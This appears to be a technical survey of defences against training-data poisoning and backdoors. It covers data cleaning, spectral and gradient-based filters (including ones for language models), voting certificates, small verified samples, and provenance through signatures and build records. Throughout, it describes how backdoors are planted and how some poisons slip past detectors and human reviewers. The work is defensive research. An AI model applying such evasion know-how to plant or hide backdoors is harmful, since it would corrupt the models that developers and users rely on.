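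The number of slices the attacker reaches matters far more than the volume of attack traffic. A 3-hour slice on the busiest host contained roughly 23,000 packets, so one attack packet in each slice would have been about 0.004% of the traffic, far less than the share needed to defeat even the simple mean-based rule. An intruder who was present throughout collection, and whose software contacts an outside server every hour, would put attack traffic in every slice without trying to mislead the detector.

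The attack works only if it looks alike each time. In another experiment, the researchers put 20 samples of attack code into every slice, using a tool that disguises each sample differently. The micro-models still labelled all 100 samples in the later training data abnormal, and the final detector performed as if the samples had been absent. Cretu and colleagues' remedy for the repeated packet was to share models between sites, which gives up the claim that the data alone is enough.

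Persistent attacks are also a problem for methods that group records by similarity. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (Zhang, Cushing and Grosso, 2022) uses DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of records, to clean records of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A record with at least 100 others nearby belongs to a group, as do its neighbours, and the method removes everything else as an outlier.

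The researchers added malicious records equal to between 5% and 20% of the normal ones. This cut the detector's accuracy to as little as 50%, no better than guessing on their balanced test set. Cleaning restored accuracy almost completely, to 84% for one of the attacks, compared with 85% originally. But a group of fewer than 100 similar malicious records, well away from the normal ones, could never count as dense. Each attack in the study supplied only 91 to 173 records, some of which went into the test set, so a longer attack might have formed a dense group of its own. If the procedure finds more than one group, it raises an alarm and calls for an expert, because density does not show which group is normal. It chooses its settings using known normal records if there are any, and otherwise reuses settings from other applications.

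Some detectors clean their data repeatedly during training. One, DUAD, periodically selects the records that look most normal and continues training on those. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) compared it with five other neural-network detectors at up to 12% contamination. On NSL-KDD, an older set of simulated network traffic, DUAD's F1 score stayed at about 0.92, while an ordinary autoencoder's fell from 0.94 to 0.81. On a newer dataset where some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, DUAD's score fell from 0.67 to 0.44. It was still the best of the six, but it could no longer identify the records to exclude.

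### Removing outliers from a model's training set

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images whose pixels looked unremarkable were outliers in the internal values of an image classifier trained on them. A backdoor trigger is very strong evidence for the attacker's chosen label, so the network learns to amplify it. The defender can therefore train a model on the suspect data and use that model's internal values to find the poisoned images.

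For each label, the method collects the network's internal representation R(xᵢ) of every image xᵢ, which is a long list of numbers, and subtracts the average R̄. It then finds the direction *v* along which the representations vary most. Each image gets the outlier score

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²,

its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender supplies an upper limit ε on the amount of poison, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every label, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

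A small group of poisoned images creates a direction of high variation if it lies far enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. This means a distance of about 7.7σ at 10% poison and 24.5σ at 1%. The method may succeed with less separation, but the formula shows why smaller amounts of poison are harder to find.

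They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten kinds of object, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark. Models trained on this data misclassified between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images as the attacker intended. After cleaning and retraining, the rate usually fell to within about one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the filter, but the new model misclassified only 2% of marked images. That backdoor had been the weakest before cleaning, at 74%, and a weak backdoor probably leaves a fainter trace.

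The defender does not know which label the attacker chose, so the method must remove images from all of them. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%, so removing the clean images did little harm here. It would do more harm if those images were rare cases that the model needed to learn.

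Attackers soon found ways to avoid leaving such a trace. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers used the spectral method to remove 135 images from sets of 800, of which 100 were poisoned, and even specified which label to examine. For most of the image pairs they tested, the method found no poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half, because the poisoned and clean images overlapped in the network's internal values.

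Researchers have since adapted the spectral method to other kinds of model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-tuned it for models that process computer code. Every attack configuration in that study succeeded in all test cases, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. The study also found that a developer comparing models might prefer the poisoned one.

A more recent method drops the comparison between examples. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example by the change it would make to a language model during fine-tuning. This change, called a gradient, is a large table of numbers, and a standard calculation breaks it into separate directions of different strengths. They convert the 16 largest strengths into shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1, and compute

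H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. In their experiments, the gradients of clean examples were mostly concentrated in a few directions, while those of poisoned examples were spread more evenly. They attribute this to poisoned examples having to teach both the normal task and the hidden response. The method looks for a gap between low and high scores and removes the examples above it. If there is no clear gap, it removes those scoring above 0.7.

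Zhao and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50% to 99.5% of cases. The filter caught every poisoned example and reduced the success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. It also caught every poisoned example when their share of the data ranged from 1% to 90%. Two clustering methods failed within that range because the poisoned examples were either too few to form a group or had become the majority. On one dataset, WebQA, more than 40% of the examples the filter removed were clean, although the model's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

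GradSentry can catch poison that makes up 90% of the data without contradicting the breakdown point of one half, because it relies on the pretrained model rather than on the majority of the examples. The model's existing knowledge determines which examples produce a concentrated gradient. Zhao and colleagues did not test what happens when the pretrained model is itself corrupted.

All the attacks in the study taught the model to add the same sentence with a malicious link to its answers. A backdoor whose output looked like an ordinary answer would be a harder test. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned data that gets past data-level filters. No filter can separate poisoned examples from clean ones if they are the same in everything it measures.

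### Votes that come with a guarantee

An alternative to filtering out poisoned records is to leave them in the data and limit their effect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into *k* separate parts, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every new input. They assign each record to a part using a hash function, a fixed calculation on the record's contents, so adding or deleting a record affects only one part and can change at most one vote per input.

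Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a road sign. Thirty-one vote for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned record moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". After nine such changes the count is 22 to 21 and the answer is still "stop", but a tenth change would make it 21 to 22. The general formula is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two answers and the brackets mean rounding down, with a small adjustment for ties. In this example *r* is 9, so no attacker could have changed the answer by adding up to nine records. Altering an existing record counts as one deletion and one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the answer is safe against only four alterations.

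The guarantee, which Levine and Feizi call a certificate, holds between any two training sets that differ by at most *r* additions and deletions, so neither set has to be clean. An operator can count the votes of models trained on suspect data and, if the attacker made at most *r* changes, conclude that clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data make mistakes too.

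Using more models allows larger certificates, but each model then learns from less data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or deleted images at which half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
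| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

The results are impressive for handwritten digits, which a model can learn to recognise from very few examples. For the objects in CIFAR-10, the certificate covers nine images out of 50,000, far fewer than the 250 that Tran and colleagues used for their smallest attack. The vote is also more than 20 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary network. Going from 50 to 250 models made both the accuracy and the certificate worse, because the individual models became too weak to agree.

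A certificate can cover at most half as many poisoned documents as there are models. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models, so to guarantee an answer against that many, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the data. Training that many large language models would be very expensive, and each would be much less capable than one trained on all the data.

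Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only the labels, as a dishonest contractor might. Every model can then learn from all the images and needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, and the accuracy was 89%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves on this kind of guarantee by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. When the models were robust, a few partitions gave stronger guarantees than very many. The calculation applies only to very wide neural networks, which excludes most models in use.

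*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to models that write text. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a change to one token can affect all the later ones. The paper distinguishes stability, where an attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, where an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

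Validity is often easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for one harmless option, 38 for another and 2 for a harmful one. Changing eleven votes could tie the two harmless options, so the output is stable against only ten changes. An attacker would have to move 32 votes to the harmful option to make it win, mostly from the leader and a few from the runner-up. If only the harmful output matters, 32 is the relevant figure.

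Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an AI agent's calls to outside tools against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the training dataset. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting among the models reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every model has to run for each token when the system is in use. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees. The certificates also cover only the data that the developer divides among the models. If all the models start from the same pretrained base, and that base already has a backdoor, they may all vote the same way when the trigger appears.

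## Starting from a small verified sample

Methods that clean a dataset using its own contents alone need the bad records to be few or to differ measurably from the rest. A defender who doubts both conditions can independently check a small number of records and judge everything else against them. This sample stays good however much of the remaining data is bad. For example, a few hundred packets that someone had confirmed as harmless would not have included the repeated attack packet that defeated Cretu and colleagues' voting method.

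In many settings, people can check a few hundred records but not the whole dataset. They can also reject any record that looks doubtful, because losing some good ones does little harm. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about image classifiers. They argue that finding some clean examples should be easier than finding all the poison, because clean examples are more alike, while poison comes in many forms, some of them new.

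### How defenders use the sample

The most direct use of a verified sample is to measure how closely each unverified record resembles the verified ones. Another is to train comparison models, as MNTD does, one of the detectors that a contaminated base set misled. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes how MNTD uses 1,000 clean images of handwritten digits to train 256 clean models and 256 deliberately poisoned ones. MNTD learns to tell the two groups apart and can then classify a model of unknown history as clean or poisoned.

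A verified sample can also set the alarm threshold, as the clean calibration data did in the water-treatment benchmark. In conformal detection, the lowest possible *p* with *n* verified records is 1/(1 + n), so a detector with a 1% false alarm target cannot flag anything until it has 99 verified records, and one with a 0.1% target needs 999. A defender with fewer has to assume something about how the scores are distributed, for example that they follow a bell curve.

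### Two confirmed poisons and twenty clean images

*SAGE* describes a filter that works with only 22 verified images because it uses confirmed poisons as well as confirmed clean examples. The filter targets clean-label poison, in which the attacker makes small changes to an image but keeps its correct label.

The researchers first train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 kinds of object, to turn each image into 256 numbers that are similar for similar images. They then freeze the network and compare every unverified image with the verified ones. The score of an image is

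g = Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ),

where sⱼ is its similarity to verified image *j*, gⱼ is 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The filter removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, each of the two poisons must carry ten times the weight of a typical clean image. With τ at 13, one of the values that training produced, this means a similarity about 0.18 higher on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

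The main tests used CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, and Tiny ImageNet, with 250 among 100,000. The table covers three attacks meant to make the trained model misclassify one chosen image. The ranges cover three strengths of alteration, with each result averaged over 20 trials.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Poisons found | Clean images discarded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
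|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 of 500 | 272–506 | 94.6% | 92.6–94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 of 500 | 336–358 | 94.6% | 93.7–94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 of 500 | 331–417 | 94.9% | 89.8–90.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope | 30% | 10% | 126 of 250 | 61 | 61.5% | 61.7% |

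The filter discards little data for the protection it gives. Against gradient matching at medium strength, the filter and a competing method called EPIC both cut attack success to 5%, but the filter removed about 900 images while EPIC removed about 20,000.

Results against backdoors were weaker. For four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 91% to 13%, 90% to 27%, 94% to 34% and 94% to 46%.

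Collecting the 22 images also takes more work than checking 22 images, because somebody has to find the two poisons. If 500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, a reviewer choosing at random would examine about 200 on average before finding two, and would have to recognise both. The method assumes that the attacker does not know which examples the defender will verify, and that the other poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would weaken them somewhat. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

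### Clean references only

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors using 30 clean images for each label and no confirmed poisons. Like Tran and colleagues, they train a classifier on the suspect data and examine its internal values.

For each suspect image, the method finds the blend of verified images with the same label that comes closest to it. If *h* stands for the suspect image's internal values and hⱼ for those of verified image *j*, it chooses weights αⱼ that minimise

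‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ²,

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and λ discourages reliance on one or two images. What the blend cannot reproduce is the residual, r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ. A brown dog on grass might be half one verified image and half another, but a trigger has no counterpart in the clean images, so it should remain in the residual.

An unusual clean image also leaves a large residual, so the method looks for a residual that many images under one label share. It fits two groups to each label's residuals, one centred on zero and one displaced in some direction, and measures the size of the displacement. It examines a label further only if its displacement exceeds the median across all labels by more than ten times the median absolute deviation. It then scores each image under that label by the length of its residual in the shared direction. The method calculates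 the score threshold from the verified images. With 30 of them, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average score.

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, choosing configurations that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence. They then removed the flagged images and retrained. As a control, they removed the same number of images from each label at random.

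| Dataset | Verified images | Poisons found | Clean images flagged | Attack success after random removal | Attack success after SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 99.7% | 1.96% | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 99.9% | 0.43% | 66.5% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 99.8% | 0.23% | 59.6% | 0.1% |

On average, the method discarded roughly 950, 210 and 230 clean images, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data. In the worst case, an attack called TaCT, it discarded about 2,900 clean images to remove 1,000 poisoned ones. When Yang and colleagues ran it on datasets with no poisoned images, it removed nothing.

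These results are much better than those of the other detectors in the comparison, several of which had the same clean images. One of them, Beatrix, found only 37% of the poisons on CIFAR-100. How a method uses its sample evidently matters as much as having one. With ten labels, 30 images per label is a few hundred images, but for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many more labels, the sample equals 6% of the training set.

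The method assumes that the attacker contributes data but does not control training, and targets a single label. An attacker who planted backdoors under most labels would raise the median displacement, so no label would stand out. The method also needs a classifier trained in full on the suspect data, which many organisations cannot afford. Zhang and colleagues tested two other detectors on a downloaded model with only its last layers trainable, and gave each detector 1,000 clean images. Confusion Training found none of the poisoned images, while ASSET found 32% for one attack and 23% for another. With the rest of the network fixed, clean and poisoned images overlapped too much to separate.

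### Drawing the sample at random

The simplest way to get a verified sample is to draw it at random from the suspect data itself. If a share *e* of the pool is poisoned, each draw is clean with probability 1 − e. In a large pool the draws are nearly independent, so the chance that *m* draws are all clean is about (1 − e)ᵐ.

| Poisoned share of the pool | 22 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws | 1,000 draws |
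|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 80% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

For a 95% chance that a random sample contains no poisoned records, the sample size *m* can be at most about 0.05/*e*, where *e* is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. That is five records if 1% is poisoned and 51 if 0.1% is. Drawing records at random without checking them therefore works only when poison is already very rare, and the defender usually does not know how rare it is.

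Some defenders have no better source than a small verified sample. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where guaranteeing clean data would mean monitoring how contributors record and upload their videos. It also notes that companies may be unwilling to supply clean data to the firms that build models for them.

### What a reviewer can see

Checking each draw by eye helps with some kinds of poison and hardly at all with others. Zeng and colleagues prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set. The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons that had only a false label and 11% of those with both a false label and an altered image. They missed over 86% of the poisons that had an altered image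 but the correct label, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random.

Reviewers miss clean-label poison because the label is correct. For example, a picture of a dog is labelled "dog", but its pixel values have been changed in a way that affects a network and means nothing to a person. The annotators saw only 32-by-32-pixel images, and Zeng and colleagues suggest testing whether higher resolution helps.

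The annotators also rejected 9% of clean images. At these error rates, if 1% of a pool were clean-label poison, about 0.95% of the accepted images would still be poisoned, and review would raise the chance that 100 images are all clean only from 37% to 39%. If the poison had both a false label and an altered image, about 0.12% of the accepted images would be poisoned, and the chance would rise to 89%.

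Starting from a small verified sample assumes honest reviewers and reliable tools. A contractor who works for the attacker could approve poisoned records, which would do more harm than mislabelling ordinary training data because every later judgement relies on the sample. An honest reviewer may also approve a poisoned record if the viewing software fetches images from their web addresses, because the picture there may be clean while the training copy is poisoned, as in split-view poisoning. A defender can mix known poisoned records into the queue to catch a reviewer who approves everything, but this won't catch one who approves only an accomplice's records. Requiring approval from two reviewers at different companies prevents one dishonest reviewer from passing a poisoned record alone, though it adds little protection against poison that neither can see.

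### Finding a clean subset automatically

Zeng and colleagues proposed Meta-Sift to replace the human reviewer. They observed that a model trained only on clean data predicts poisoned data badly, so Meta-Sift looks for the split of a dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest error on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so a small second network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, and the two networks train together. Several such pairs then score randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and Meta-Sift keeps the images with the highest average weight under each label.

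On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned images among them in any of the twelve attack settings, although up to a third of the images under the target label were poisoned. Five older methods mostly let some poison through, and in many cases did worse than random selection. A repair method called I-BAU reduced a backdoor's success rate from 97% to 13% with a truly clean sample and to 11% with Meta-Sift's selection, but the rate stayed at 97% with a random sample. The 1,000 selected images were still clean when Zeng and colleagues used knowledge of the method to try to disguise the poisons.

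Meta-Sift still assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, which is also the main condition for cleaning a dataset from within. It can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference sample but not to train a good model. *SAGE* used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, and caught at most 105 of 500 poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to find some clean images, which is easier than finding all the poisoned ones.

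Later work has kept the idea but criticised the details. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* objects that a defender must know the share of poisoned samples, or guess a cut-off, to identify them. *Q-Detection* (2025) treats Meta-Sift as the state of the art but describes it as computationally demanding. Zeng and colleagues, however, ran it on CIFAR-10 in minutes and were more concerned about memory.

Zhang and colleagues build a clean set in stages, for cases where the downloaded model may be corrupted too. They start with a few images that fall in the largest group under their label in every network layer examined, and that keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. They then train the model to forget these images while it learns the rest. They add the images that the model now predicts worst to the clean set, because these are probably similar to the forgotten ones. This method also relies on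 most images under each label being clean.

### When the sample contains poison

Several studies have tested repair methods by deliberately adding poisoned examples to the verified sample. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, which both fine-tune a backdoored model on the sample. *GARD* (2026) tests a repair method for models that link images with text, using a sample of 20,000 images, 20 for each of 1,000 labels. The poisoned examples carried the trigger and the attacker's target label.

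| Repair method | Sample size | Poisons in the sample | Attack success, clean sample | Attack success, contaminated sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 30 | 19% | 63% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 | 13% | 82% |
| *GARD* | 20,000 | 1 | 0.8% | 19% |
| *GARD* | 20,000 | 2 | 0.8% | 69% |

A random draw of 20,000 samples from a pool with only 0.01% poison would contain two poisoned samples on average. The model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 60% to 61% throughout, so it did not reveal the poisoning.

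At least one method is less fragile. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a detector whose AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of its trusted set carried the attacker's trigger, and to 0.931 at 5%. Poison from a different attack had almost no effect at 1%. The three repair methods train the model on the sample, so poisoned examples can teach it the backdoor again. If a method only compares new inputs with the sample, each poisoned example may make anomalies just slightly harder to distinguish, but one detector on one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

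*SAGE* does not test what happens when a poison is wrongly verified as clean, but its formula gives a rough idea. If an unverified poison closely resembles all the poisons in the verified sample and little else, misfiling one of those as clean lowers the unverified poison's score from nearly 1 to about two-thirds, and the filter still removes it. Misfiling a second lowers the score to just under one half, and the filter keeps the unverified poison.

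### What a clean sample can leave out

A sample can be clean and still represent normal behaviour poorly. Suppose a monthly backup accounts for 0.5% of a network's legitimate records. The chance that 100 random records include none of it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. A detector calibrated on a sample without backups may raise an alarm at every backup, and a filter based on that sample may delete the backups from the training data. Meta-Sift probably makes this problem worse, because it selects images whose weights stay high under random changes, and those images are likely to be typical.

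Spreading the sample across known categories helps a great deal. With two verified clean images from each label, *SAGE* reports losing 180 to 220 clean images, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers chose the clean images without regard to label. (The main results for the same attacks give higher losses, 347 to 506, but these are still far below 1,500.) A defender can do this only for categories that are already known.

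The sample may also have no records from the part of the data where the intruder was active. If a company verifies traffic from office hours and the intruder works at night, it cannot use the sample to distinguish the intruder's activity from legitimate night-time maintenance, because the sample contains neither. Verifying more daytime traffic would not help. The company needs night-time records that the intruder never touched, and if the intruder was present throughout collection, these can only come from an older archive with a verifiable date.

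## Relying on recorded origin and signatures

An older archive helps only if the operator can establish its date and show that nobody has altered it since. The operator can rarely do either from the records alone, because an intruder who can change a record can usually change its date too. The third approach therefore relies on provenance, meaning who produced the data, when, and what each person or program did to it afterwards.

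The argument for this approach is that poisoned data can look clean. Zeng and colleagues' professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that kept their correct labels, and the poisons in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* overlapped with clean images even in the network's internal values. It is much harder to hide that a photograph came from a particular supplier on 3 March if somebody recorded this at the time and the attacker cannot rewrite the record. Provenance also does not assume that most of the data is clean, so it works equally well whether 1% or 90% of it is bad.

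### Hashes, signatures, logs and build records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the hash can therefore check a large dataset for changes by recomputing its hash and comparing the two. But if the hash is stored on the same server as the dataset, an intruder can replace both.

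A digital signature solves this problem. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file and the key. An intruder on the server can replace the file but cannot sign the replacement without the private key. The person checking still has to know whose public key it is.

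A thief who steals the private key can sign files without the owner noticing. A public transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a list of signing events that anyone can read and that its operator can extend but not secretly rewrite. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect the change. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million. The log also dates each signature, but it helps key owners discover a theft only if they check it for signatures they never made.

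A signed build record is a statement from the system that produced a file. It lists the inputs, the process that ran and the hash of the output. For a trained model, the inputs would be the dataset, the training code, the settings and any base model.

### One dataset from collection to release

Suppose a company photographs 100,000 road signs, pays contractors to label them, shrinks the images and trains a classifier. The table shows what the company could sign at each step.

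| Step | What somebody signs | Tampering this exposes | Tampering this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The hash, time and place of each photograph | Swapping a photograph later | Putting a sticker on the real sign before taking the photograph |
| Labelling | Each labeller's own labels | Changing a label afterwards | A labeller who deliberately gives a false label |
| Resizing | The new image, the original's hash and the program used | An image that does not match its original when someone repeats the resizing | A malicious resizing program that everybody trusts |
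| Storage | Every addition to the database | Editing or deleting old entries | Additions from a stolen account |
| Training | Hashes of the data, code, starting weights and finished model | Substituting another model after training | A training platform that lies about its inputs |
| Release | Hashes of all the model's files | An altered or counterfeit download | Anything that went wrong earlier |

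Each record includes hashes from the previous step, so an investigator can trace the released model back to the photographs. If an intruder replaces 500 images in storage, the new images' hashes won't match the signed ones, and the company can stop before it trains on them.

Official guidance recommends most of these steps. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to sign the original data, have whoever revises it sign the revision, and keep the history in a signed database that allows additions but no edits. Permanent changes, such as cropping an image, should become new entries. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort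 the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies also advise organisations that use other people's datasets or models to consider requiring a formal certificate that these contain no *known* compromised data. Such a certificate offers limited assurance, because a developer who has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign one.

### Standards for signing models

A model release usually contains many files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing these files together, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry group. The signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so developers do not have to repackage the model. They can sign with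 company certificates, ordinary keys or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity so that the developer has no long-term key to protect.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a user checking a Sigstore signature supplies the identity that should have signed the model. This step matters because the criminals who published the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed it under their own identity, and the signature would have been valid. The check would have failed only for a user who supplied OpenAI's identity.

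SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build record resists forgery. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

- Level 0 requires nothing.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built, but anyone can easily forge it.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, which exposes tampering after the build.
- Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps, which protects against tampering during the build.

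The malicious torchtriton package in December 2022 came from a public index rather than PyTorch's own server. An installer that required a signed record from PyTorch's build platform would have rejected it. But SLSA's build levels cover the build process, not the quality of the inputs, so a model trained on poisoned photographs could still have a fully accurate Level 3 record.

A bill of materials for AI lists a model's datasets, base models and software libraries. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, an organisation can search its bills to find every model that used it. OMS did not include this information at its release, though Maruseac and colleagues say the group is working on adding training data sources and other details. On GitHub, the user ralphbean asked whether the model's signature should also cover the hashes of bills of materials. If it doesn't, someone could attach a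 different bill to a signed model, unless the bill has its own signature and includes the model's hash.

### How much is signed

Very few public models had signatures when researchers last counted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face (0.21%), and only two verified organisations had any signed changes. Signatures were also hard for outsiders to check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not expose users' public keys, so the researchers relied on the site's own display of which signatures were valid.

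Both studies predate OMS and examined signatures on individual changes, not on complete releases. The share may have risen since. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

Often a model cannot be traced back to its data simply because its publisher has not disclosed the training datasets. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% had disclosed training datasets. A signature on one of the other models could establish who released it, but would not help an outsider find out what data it was trained on.

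### Proof-of-learning

The accuracy of a signed training record still depends on the honesty of whoever ran the training. A contractor could train on undisclosed data and then sign a record that lists only the approved dataset. A checker can test the record by repeating parts of the training.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, designed to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work done on other people's computers. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts this log for the checker and signs it.

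The checker first examines the starting weights. These should either look like random draws from the distribution the developer claims or come with a proof of their own. For a fine-tuned model, the chain of proofs must therefore extend back through the base model to random weights. The checker then finds the largest changes between saved weights in each epoch (one full pass through the data), and repeats the training that supposedly produced them. The check passes if

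d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W is the developer's saved weights, W′ is the checker's result, d is the distance between them and δ is a tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small, while someone fabricating a log cheaply is likely to need large jumps.

The computation needed for checking depends on how often the developer saves. Each epoch in the experiments had 390 steps. If the developer saved every 39 steps and the checker repeated only the largest interval in each epoch, checking would take a tenth of the original computation. Saving less often would reduce storage but lengthen each interval the checker had to repeat.

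The tolerance is necessary because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after each addition, and graphics processors (GPUs) may add the same numbers in different orders. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

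These tiny differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues repeated a full run of 78,000 steps on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. The repeated run produced a model about 95% as far from the original as a model trained independently from a different start. Repeating a single step gave 0.1% of that distance. A checker can therefore verify a run by repeating short intervals, but not by repeating the whole run and comparing the final models. A setting that makes the software more deterministic reduced the difference over a full run to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

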